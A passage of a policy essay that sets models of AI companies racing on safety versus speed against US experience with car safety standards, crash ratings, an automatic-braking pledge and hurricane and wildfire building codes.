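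Devoting more computing power to safety helps, but less than it first appears to, because companies also do more capability research. In the main example, a rule raises the share of computing power each company uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The companies then increase the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all they have left. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on pace, it would be 4.1 percent. Gan finds that companies also race faster if safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

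On this basis Gan predicts that the 2026 White House Accord will not slow development, since it leaves each company free to choose its pace. The model also predicts that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would fail, because each company would gain by speeding up again. The Accord's audits may still lower the risk by improving safety work, but the model doesn't cover how well the audits function, so it can't be used to estimate the size of that improvement.

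In the model, the one alternative to a binding rule on pace is full publication. If every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, so moving faster still gives them some advantage. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, would also read the findings.

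### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan presents these figures as a scenario and does not claim to estimate the real risk. Three inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgement: the 18 months, the 75 percent, and a fall in the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent if the government caps each company's risk. Gan assumed the discount rate and the size of the prize. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, and then chose the κ that makes the model produce that share.

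The prize therefore matters partly because of the model's assumptions. At that speed, another month of delay would cut the hazard by 8.3 percent, so the companies must have a strong reason not to wait, and the prize is the only one left in the model. Nobody has measured κ, and halving it lowers research to 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent, while doubling it raises them to 95 and 81 percent.

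A lower level of danger also narrows the gap. If racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, a racing company's threshold is 1.7 percent, about seven times that of the common rule. The common rule then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to about 4 percent. If racing carries less than about a 12 percent probability of catastrophe, or takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the probability for a full-speed race should be higher.

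The most important assumption is probably that safety research makes progress during a delay. If it made none, an extra month would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not require a delay. The direction of the main result is more reliable than its size. As long as delay lowers the hazard, a company that bears part of the danger and competes for a prize will require a larger reduction in hazard to justify a month of delay than the group would.

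### The number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that competition shifts effort from safety to speed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies increases both the share that goes to speed and the risk of disaster. In Gan's model, moving from two companies to four raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 81 percent.

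Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a certain number of companies, each one keeps racing even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by its rivals, so it may as well try to win. The researchers told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing heavily in it.

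The effect of limits on computing power changes at the same number of companies. More resources per company always speed up AGI, but when there are few companies, extra resources can also reduce the risk because each company can do more safety work. Limits on computing power could then do harm, and the best policy might combine fewer competitors with more support for each. That policy would conflict with the usual aim of competition law and would suit the companies that remained.

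One company can do more in this model than in Gan's. If it can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Anthropic's old pledge to pause was hardly such a commitment, since the company could withdraw it. A company that can't make a credible commitment on its own may prefer a law that binds all companies. UChicago Harris explains that this gives companies a reason besides public spirit to call for regulation. A company can therefore support rules out of self-interest without trying to keep out smaller rivals.

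### When companies can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each company chooses a research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and find that profit-seeking firms can sometimes hold each other to a safe pace without government involvement.

In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the fastest possible speed of AI development. The two firms face no risk while the more advanced of their AI systems stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes further, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing together at the speed of safety knowledge.

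The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which the model summarises in a single number, λ. It also depends on α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible because either firm gains by racing.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing.
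- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and a firm can do better than race all the time even against a rival that does.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9. Measured against their current rate of profit, two level firms each earn 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But if a firm that is slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the firm earns only 0.340. The race can therefore continue just because each firm expects the other to race.

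In the middle range, firms can keep a promise to pace if both will race forever once either breaks it. That threat works only if they notice a breach quickly. Frontier developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see how far they have advanced. If safety knowledge moves at half of full speed and a breach stays hidden for six months, the firm that broke its promise gains a lead of three months of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this range, if the hazard can't rise too far, pacing survives only when the detection delay is short enough. Above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any delay.

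They suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could help by revealing internal progress before release. The Accord's auditors could do the same, a use that Gan's model leaves out. If the auditors told rival companies how capable each other's unreleased models were, a voluntary agreement on pace might become possible, but the Accord does not require them to share this information.

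The result also requires executives to believe that racing is dangerous for their own firms. If they think that risk is small, they will race no matter how well they can observe each other. In this model, a disaster that killed thousands of people but left the companies' profits intact would give them no reason to slow down.

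## Car safety: advertising, ratings, an industry agreement and federal standards

Economists who model AI companies have little data on what buyers will pay for safety. Carmakers have been selling safety since the 1950s, and the United States has tried four ways of making cars safer: advertising, federal standards, published crash-test ratings and a voluntary agreement among manufacturers. Buyers can see some safety features, such as seat belts, but others stay hidden until a crash.

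### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955 Ford launched its new models with an advertising campaign about surviving crashes, which no carmaker had tried on that scale. Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way slowly when the driver hit it, and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16 extra, or $25 with seat belts. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, Ford supplied both packages at cost. Ford also raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to $21.8 million, and spent a third of that on safety advertising.

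Customers wanted the equipment more than Ford had expected. Ford reported that 45 percent of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, though the figure for belts is 11.2 percent in another count. By comparison, only 4 percent had ordered power steering in its first year, and 25 percent automatic transmission. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to selling 50 a month. General Motors (GM), which had decided not to offer belts, added them as an option that autumn.

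This was a small race to the top, but it ended within months. In January 1956, with GM's Chevrolet ahead in sales, Ford's management ordered a return to styling and horsepower. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", a saying that appears in The Henry Ford museum's note on the campaign, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

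The sales figures don't support the saying. Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, although GM had restyled the Chevrolet and Ford had barely changed its cars. A rise of less than one point doesn't prove that the campaign helped, but it makes the campaign hard to call a failure. Ronan also cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who wrote that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of collisions put people off buying any car.

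The sceptics are partly right, because about six in seven Ford buyers turned down seat belts offered at cost. Across the industry, perhaps 5 to 7 percent of buyers ordered them. Many people believed they were safer being thrown from the car in a crash, although researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury.

Buyers also couldn't tell a good seat belt from a bad one. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, bought 39 brands in 1956, and two thirds failed its minimum standard, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. Manufacturers had no common standard for belts until late 1955, partly because their own trade association had opposed an earlier attempt to write one.

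Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and cost 200,000 lives. This estimate is far too high because it assumes that everyone would have bought belts and worn them. In 1983, 15 years after belts became standard in all new cars, fewer than 15 percent of people used them.

### The 1966 act and its standards

In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set minimum safety standards for all new cars. The first standards took effect in 1968, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes them. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, whereas builders usually need an inspector's approval. But NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer, test it and order a recall if it fails, so a manufacturer that cheats has a fair chance of being caught.

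The most thorough estimate of the standards' effect comes from NHTSA's own researchers. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, calculate that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. They attribute 552,174 of these (64 percent) to the federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release announcing the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000.

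To separate voluntary adoption from the effect of the standard, Simons and colleagues take the share of cars that had a device in the last model year before NHTSA proposed to require it. They count that share as voluntary in every later year and attribute the rest to the standard. If 30 percent of cars had the device before the proposal and all of them had it two years later, they count 30 percentage points as voluntary and attribute the other 70 to the standard.

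This probably gives the standards too much credit for devices that were already spreading quickly. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was in 17 percent of light trucks in 2004 and 49 percent in 2007. NHTSA did not propose requiring it until September 2006, and some of the later growth would surely have happened anyway. The researchers also give the standards too little credit in one respect, because they assume that equipment fitted early was as good as the standard later required, which was not always true.

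Federal standards accounted for 18 percent of the lives saved in 1968 and 69 percent in 2019. The early standards mostly covered devices that were already common, while later ones covered devices that few cars had at the time.

By 2019 the average new car carried $2,428 worth of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965, and it weighed 239 pounds more as a result. Over the whole period, the equipment attributed to the standards produced about $18.60 in benefits for each dollar spent, compared with $13.80 for the voluntary equipment. Most of that benefit is the value placed on longer and healthier lives. Counting only avoided costs such as medical bills and lost work, the benefits were $3.90 and $3.10 per dollar. Manufacturers had therefore left out devices that were at least as good value as those they fitted voluntarily.

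Seat belts saved many more lives as more people wore them. Use rose from under 15 percent in 1983 to over 80 percent in 2007, as states required it and police enforced the laws.

### Peltzman's argument

In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that the standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to be careful and may drive faster. This would lead to more crashes, and some of the harm would fall on pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect. Peltzman also thought that buyers would have demanded some of the equipment without a law.

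To test this, he fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the number of young drivers. He then used the model to predict how many people would have died in the following years if nothing had changed. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the required devices, but the actual number of deaths was not well below the model's prediction. Fewer occupants died than predicted, but more pedestrians did.

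Peltzman's result depends heavily on whether the pre-1966 pattern would have continued. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that Peltzman had also mixed cars with vehicles that the standards did not cover. Robertson later compared cars by model year and found fewer occupant deaths in those built to the standards, with no increase in pedestrian deaths. In 1984 the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham found signs that drivers did take more risks, but the effect was too small to cancel the gains. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that state seat-belt laws reduced occupant deaths, with no significant increase in deaths among other road users.

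Some drivers probably do drive less carefully when they are better protected, as Peltzman argued, but he was probably wrong that this cancels the benefit. His argument is still a useful warning about NHTSA's figures, because an estimate of how well a device protects people in a crash can miss extra crashes caused by drivers who feel safer.

### The interlock and the airbag

A mandate can also fail politically. For the 1974 model year, NHTSA required most new cars to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. It increased belt use, but drivers hated it. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or warning buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds.

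The seat-belt interlock annoyed people on every trip but helped them only in a crash. AI misuse filters have the same weakness. Making a safeguard compulsory doesn't remove the annoyance, and voters can then blame the government for it.

Manufacturers resisted airbags. In 1969 NHTSA first proposed requiring passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. Manufacturers could comply with either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. Successive administrations then adopted, postponed, dropped and revived the requirement. From 1974 to 1976, GM offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars and sold about 10,000, far fewer than it had planned for.

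A 1977 rule would have phased in passive restraints from the 1982 model year, but the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981. NHTSA explained that manufacturers now planned to use automatic belts in almost all cars, and that owners could detach these belts and leave them off. State Farm, an insurer that paid for crash injuries, challenged the decision in court.

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for State Farm. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA had to explain why it had not considered requiring airbags instead. The Court described the industry's campaign against airbags as "the regulatory equivalent of war". It established that an agency needs good reasons to repeal a safety rule as well as to make one, but it did not order NHTSA to require airbags.

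A new rule followed in 1984, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year, nearly three decades after the first proposal. Airbags would have saved some of the people who died during the delay. But the 1981 repeal failed partly because an outsider had the right to challenge it, and nobody had a similar right when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in 2026.

### How ratings make safety visible

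A buyer can't judge how well a car's frame will hold up in a crash. Since the late 1970s NHTSA has crashed new models and published the results, which now appear as stars on the window sticker. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, started its own tests in 1995. In the first test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hit a barrier with 40 percent of its front. The IIHS gives each model one of four grades, from good to poor, so a buyer can compare two cars without knowing engineering.

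Ratings let the market reward safety above the legal minimum. For instance, a car that only just met the federal roof-strength standard published in 2009 would earn the institute's second-lowest grade, marginal.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They compare actual deaths with the number expected if the share of cars rated good had never risen. For example, 1,000 people might die in side crashes in a year when 80 percent of cars are rated good, up from 10 percent. If a good rating cuts the risk of death by 40 percent, about 1,412 people would have died at the old share, so the estimate would be 412 lives saved.

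All three researchers work for the institute, and their method attributes nearly every improvement in the grades to it. They exclude cars built without airbags or stability control after those features became mandatory, which removes some of the overlap with federal standards. But stronger frames might have spread without the ratings, and they do not adjust the estimate for driver age or car weight. The figure can't be added to NHTSA's because the two counts may include some of the same lives.

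The evidence on sales is thinner. In May 2013 the institute published the results of a new test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. The Subaru Forester did well and the Jeep Patriot got the lowest grade. The institute then surveyed dealers, who reported that Forester sales had risen by 14 percent and Patriot sales had fallen by 2 percent (IIHS, *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*). The institute's president, Adrian Lund, said that safety sells.

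However, Subaru's sales as a whole rose by 11 percent, so the Forester did only slightly better than the rest of the brand. The institute suggests that one good result improved the reputation of every Subaru, but Subaru may simply have been having a good year. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, an account of the same survey, concludes that sales of the Patriot and interest in it did not change. So a manufacturer could apparently ignore a bad grade for a while without losing many customers.

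Manufacturers also learn to design for the test. The quarter-front test at first struck only the driver's side, and some manufacturers strengthened only that side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good grade, and only one would have earned that grade again. The institute added a passenger-side test the next year.

A crash test can also be more severe than most real crashes. *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* notes that NHTSA runs its frontal test at 35 miles per hour, while about 98 percent of frontal crashes in the United States happen at lower speeds. A car designed to do well in the severe test may protect people less well in ordinary crashes. The paper cites a simulation in which a slower test would reduce serious injuries.

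Most ratings cover the safety of the people inside the car, who are also the ones choosing it. But for several years, the institute has given its safety awards only to cars with a system that detects pedestrians, so a buyer who just wants an award-winning car also pays to protect strangers. A trusted AI rating could have the same effect if it combined reliability, which customers want, with resistance to weapons misuse.

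### The braking agreement of 2016

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. NHTSA and the insurers' institute negotiated an agreement in which 20 manufacturers that made almost all the cars sold in the United States promised in March 2016 to make the system standard. Under the agreement, at least 95 percent of each company's lighter vehicles had to have it by the production year ending in August 2023.

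According to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*, the agreement was meant to get the technology into cars faster than a rule could. At the signing, NHTSA estimated that it would be three years faster, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety expected it to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in that time.

All 20 manufacturers kept the promise. Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla had done so by 2019. A year later, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), ten had reached the target, but five still equipped fewer than half of their vehicles with automatic braking. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler cars, then went from 43 percent in 2021 to over 95 percent in 2022 (IIHS, *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*, 2022).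 GM went from 73 to 98 percent in the final year.

IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) estimates that the agreement would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. Some manufacturers finished early, which suggests they would have fitted the brakes anyway, so the agreement's effect is smaller than these figures. The agreement probably mattered most for the companies that rushed to meet the deadline.

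Several conditions made the promise easy to keep:

- **The feature was cheap.** The required performance was low, and manufacturers were already putting the sensors in many models.
- **Buyers benefited.** The brakes prevent damage to the owner's car as well as the one in front. The institute and the magazine Consumer Reports also rewarded cars that had them, which raised *b*, the market's payment for the safeguard.
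- **Anyone could check progress.** Each manufacturer sent NHTSA a percentage every year, and the public could read it.
- **There were few companies.** With only 20 names on the list, journalists could easily pick out the ones that were behind.
- **The regulator could act.** NHTSA had the power to write a rule if the agreement failed.

The last condition was weaker than it looks, because a rule would have applied to all 20 companies, including those that had kept their promise. A single company that fell behind mainly risked embarrassment, which was apparently enough of a penalty when keeping the promise cost little.

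The agreement's target was also an average across each manufacturer's vehicles, so a manufacturer could meet it while leaving most of its heavier vehicles without automatic emergency brakes. Manufacturers had until the production year starting in September 2025 to include vehicles weighing between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. In 2023 GM already met the 95 percent target with these included, although only 6 percent of its heavier vehicles had the brakes, compared with 78 percent of Ford's. Heavy vehicles do the most damage to whatever they hit, so the brakes were missing where people outside the vehicle most needed them.

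AI developers meet one of these conditions because few companies train frontier models. A promise to publish test results before each release would meet most of the others, but a promise to delay a profitable model would meet far fewer.

### The federal braking rule

Consumer groups asked NHTSA for a binding rule in 2016. NHTSA refused in January 2017, partly because the industry agreement already existed. In November 2021 Congress ordered the government to write a rule, and NHTSA issued it in 2024. The agreement may therefore have sped up the adoption of basic automatic braking but delayed better systems. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what the rule requires.

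| | Agreement of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision entirely at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Vehicles covered | 95 percent of each company's production | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds |
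| Deadline for most vehicles | August 2023 | September 2029 |

Stopping from 62 miles per hour is much harder than slowing from 25 to 15. A car that slows from 25 to 15 loses almost two thirds of its kinetic energy, but it still hits the car in front. Stopping from 62 requires shedding about six times as much energy as stopping from 25, and the system has to recognise the danger from much farther away. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

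The manufacturers that had kept the agreement fought the rule. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, first asked NHTSA to reconsider, but in November 2024 the agency made only small changes. The Alliance sued in January 2025. In its press release, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it called automatic braking "a game-changing safety technology". But it argued that the new standard was "practically impossible with available technology" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). It also warned that cars would brake when there was no danger and would cost more. NHTSA had estimated the extra cost at about $23 per vehicle, which the industry considered far too low.

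The new Trump administration reviewed the rule, and in February 2025 the court put the lawsuit on hold at the government's request. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a new one, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* implies that the change is final. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light.

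That supports the manufacturers' claim that the standard is hard to meet, but does not show that meeting it is impossible. Companies also have less reason to solve a problem by 2029 if they expect the government to postpone the deadline. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group noted that the same department was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

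The darkness test protects pedestrians, whom the 2016 agreement did not cover and whose safety drivers have less reason to pay for. This part of the rule could add the most to what the market and the agreement have already achieved. Until the rule's deadline, manufacturers may legally sell new cars without automatic brakes, although almost none do.

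## Building codes and voluntary standards above them

Unlike a carmaker, an American builder usually has to satisfy a local inspector before anyone may move in. The inspector applies a building code, which sets the legal minimum requirements for construction. The industry also has voluntary standards stricter than the code, and researchers have compared hurricane damage to houses built to each.

### From model code to occupancy certificate

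Hurricanes lift off roofs that are poorly attached, so builders in exposed places tie the roof to the walls with metal straps. Once the ceiling is up, a buyer can't see whether the straps are there. In most of the United States, a rule requiring them reaches a particular house in six steps:

1. **A standards body drafts a model code.** The main one is the International Code Council (ICC), a non-profit that revises its codes every three years. Anyone may propose a change. Committees of officials, builders and others hold hearings on it, and government members cast the final votes.
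2. **A state or city adopts the code.** The model has no legal force until then. Some states adopt it whole, some amend it, and some let local governments make their own changes.
3. **An official reviews the plans.** If the drawings don't show the straps, the builder has to correct them.
4. **The local government issues a permit.** Officials can stop work that starts without one.
5. **Inspectors visit the site.** They come at set stages, before the next stage hides the work. They check the straps while the frame is still open.
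6. **The local government issues a certificate of occupancy.** This follows the last inspection, and without it nobody may lawfully move in.

States do not adopt everything in the model code. *Reforming US Building Codes*, a critique from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gives the example of fire sprinklers in new houses. The model code has required them since 2009, but only California and Maryland have put the rule into force statewide, and 29 states forbid local governments to require sprinklers. Builders' associations campaigned against the rule. Their opposition may have been justified, since a study in Massachusetts found that sprinklers in every new house would cost more than they were worth.

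The certificate makes the code much harder to ignore than a rule backed only by fines. Suppose a builder can save $3,000 by leaving out the straps. If the only penalty is a $10,000 fine and the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected penalty is $1,000, so a builder who cares only about money leaves them out. If instead an inspector has an even chance of noticing before the walls are closed, and adding the straps then costs $8,000 including the delay, leaving them out costs $4,000 on average, so the same builder fits them from the start.

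A builder can't hand over a house until the inspector is satisfied, and pays interest on it in the meantime. The inspector can withhold approval without a prosecutor having to prove anything. This gives officials a great deal of power, and they can hold up a sound building because they are slow or mistaken. Aircraft also need approval before use, although their manufacturers do part of the checking.

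Structural engineers also have a personal reason to be careful, because they stamp the plans they approve and are directly responsible if a design fault brings the building down (Warden, 2026, *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*). California began licensing civil engineers after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928, killing about 400 people. Software engineers have no similar licensing or personal responsibility.

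### Florida's statewide code

Florida had building codes when Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992, but they were not enough. The storm destroyed 25,000 homes, damaged about four times as many and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*. The Regulatory Review's *Building for Disaster* (2017) says that building practices and code enforcement had been getting worse for 20 years. The International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* adds that rules varied across 67 counties and more than 400 municipalities.

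The state replaced the local codes with a single statewide code, which took effect in 2002, and required licensed inspectors. New homes needed stronger connections between roof and walls, thicker roof decking and, in some areas, windows and doors that could withstand flying debris.

*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) compares insurance payments on Florida homes built before and after the statewide code. The payments cover 2001 to 2010, when seven hurricanes made landfall in the state. The code reduced wind losses by up to 72 percent, because owners made fewer and smaller claims. Each dollar of extra building cost saved about $6 in losses, and the code paid for itself in roughly eight years.

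The size of the return is uncertain. A 2017 draft estimated that the code added $3,254 to the cost of an average new home and saved $2.37 per dollar spent over 50 years. The researchers' article that October gave a range of $2.67 to $7.93, depending on which losses they counted. Savings exceed the added cost in all these estimates, but the wide variation suggests that the result depends heavily on assumptions. *Building code economic performance under variable wind risk* also finds that the code passes a cost-benefit test in general but fails it if builders use a more expensive kind of protection against flying debris.

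A newer study found a smaller effect. In *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?*, Wolf and Takeuchi searched drone and satellite pictures taken after Hurricane Irma in 2017 for the blue tarps that people put over damaged roofs, and checked the results against repair permits. Using data on more than a million homes in eight counties, they compared those built just before the code took effect with those built just after. Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026) reports that homes built to the code were about 22 percent less likely to suffer wind damage, and that the damage was about 27 percent less severe.

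The difference in method probably explains some of the gap between 22 and 72 percent. Builders in 2001 remembered Andrew, so their houses make a tougher comparison than houses from the 1970s. Some older homes also had new roofs, which had to meet the new code. And tarps indicate only roof damage, whereas insurance claims can include rain damage inside the house.

Wolf and Takeuchi found that the 2004 edition of the code reduced damage further, but they saw no clear effect from the 2007 and 2010 editions. They also found that before Irma, buyers paid about 1.7 percent more for homes built under the 2002 code than for slightly older ones. On a $280,000 home that is about $4,800, close to the $4,930 average cost of the code's requirements. Buyers couldn't see the straps, but they could look up when a house was built and learn from the code what it should contain. A mandate can therefore ease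 Akerlof's problem of hidden quality.

Despite the code's strong results, some people in Florida were trying to weaken it by 2017 because of rising construction costs. The three researchers observed that support for strict codes fades as people forget the last hurricane. One of them adds, in an article on PreventionWeb, that many local officials fear strict codes will drive development elsewhere. This fear resembles the worry that AI companies will move to countries with lenient rules.

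### When a new code is weaker than the old one

Dehring and Halek (2014), in *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses?*, found a much less favourable result. They studied 264 homes on the barrier islands of Lee County, Florida, where Hurricane Charley came ashore in 2004. The county had joined the federal flood insurance programme in 1984 and adopted its building rules. In the flood zone where rising water was expected without strong waves, damaged homes built under the federal rules had almost 57 percent more damage than similarly placed homes built earlier.

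The likely explanation is that the county's own code, which dated from the 1970s, had been stricter. The federal rules lowered the minimum building height for 63 of the 98 properties that could be compared in that zone, and raised it for only ten. They also allowed weaker foundations. The 21 damaged homes that stood where the old code would have required piles driven deep into the ground lost 26 percent of their value on average, compared with 18 percent for the others.

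The study is small and concerns an earlier change, so it provides little evidence about the 2002 code. It does show that a national minimum can reduce safety if local governments adopt it in place of stricter rules. Flood regulation seems to have worked where there was no stricter rule to displace. *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) estimates that it reduced expected flood damage in Florida by 60 percent, and that about a quarter of that reduction came from people building elsewhere.

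Dehring and Halek also noticed a rush to build ahead of a stricter rule. In 1991 Florida moved a coastal line inland and applied special requirements to construction on its seaward side. Owners there obtained 23 permits that year, all before the change took effect on 30 May.

### The national estimates

The most widely quoted figure for building codes comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), which found that adopting the latest codes saves $11 for every $1 spent and adds only about 1 percent to construction costs. Three federal agencies and four private sponsors paid for the study. ENR's *Adopting Latest Codes Helps Mitigate Natural Hazards, Study Says* explains that the study compares places that adopt the latest codes with places that still use codes from the 1990s, so the $11 figure measures the gain from updating a code rather than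 from having one at all.

The International Code Council's *New National Institute of Building Sciences Study on Mitigation* (2019) estimates that the codes save $6 per dollar spent for floods, $10 for hurricane winds and $12 for earthquakes. The council publishes and sells these codes. The figures are also engineers' estimates of losses over many years, which are harder to check than insurance claims after a storm.

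According to PreventionWeb's *Natural hazard mitigation saves* (2019), the study also found that building beyond the code saves $4 per dollar spent. That return is lower than the return on the code itself, as expected if the code already covers the cheapest improvements, but it is still good. If owners acted on such returns without being required to, building to voluntary standards would be common.

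### Fires in places with and without a code

California's wildfire building rules allow a direct test of whether owners protect their homes when they are not required to. After a fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people in 1991, the state began to require ignition-resistant roofs, and in 2008 it added rules for walls, windows, vents and decks. The rules covered only parts of the state. Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington had no statewide rules at the time, but they had many programmes that told owners how to protect their homes or helped them pay for it.

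For *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2026), Baylis and Boomhower collected records of nearly all American homes exposed to wildfires since 2000, including those that survived. They compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, so that the houses faced almost the same flames. In their 2021 draft, they reported that a house built in 2008 or later was about 40 percent less likely to burn down than one built in 1990. The improvement appeared immediately after each change in the code. Newer houses had no similar advantage in places without a code, in California or in other states.

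So information and encouragement had little detectable effect, even though the owners' own homes were at stake. Owners may have underestimated the danger, or expected insurance to cover it. Those who built to the code also received nothing for protecting their neighbours, whose houses were about 6 percent less likely to burn if they stood within 10 metres.

The researchers find that meeting the code has clear net benefits for new homes in the most dangerous areas, especially where houses stand close together, but they do not conclude that every house should meet it. Bringing an existing home fully up to the standard is expensive, and they calculate that it is justified only where the hazard is extreme.

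### FORTIFIED homes in Alabama

FORTIFIED is a voluntary standard for houses in windy places, and probably the best case for market incentives in this industry. The Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety, a research body separate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, developed it using a wind tunnel large enough to hold a house. The standard has three levels: Roof, Silver and Gold. An independent evaluator inspects the work, and the institute checks the evaluator's evidence before it issues a certificate.

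The standard got its first large test when Hurricane Sally hit the Alabama coast in September 2020. The Alabama Department of Insurance's *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025), written with the University of Alabama, covers 40,195 insured houses, of which 7,417 were FORTIFIED. The researchers compared simple averages, then left out damage from falling trees, which the standard isn't meant to prevent, and then matched each FORTIFIED house with the nearest ordinary one within a quarter of a mile. Depending on the method and the FORTIFIED level, FORTIFIED houses had 55 to 74 percent fewer claims than ordinary ones, and their average claim was 14 to 40 percent smaller.

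The department runs the state's programme to promote FORTIFIED, and its commissioner writes in the foreword that he wanted to "shout the good news from the rooftops". People who choose a certified house may also take better care of it. But the different methods give similar results, and matching houses with close neighbours removes most differences in wind and rain.

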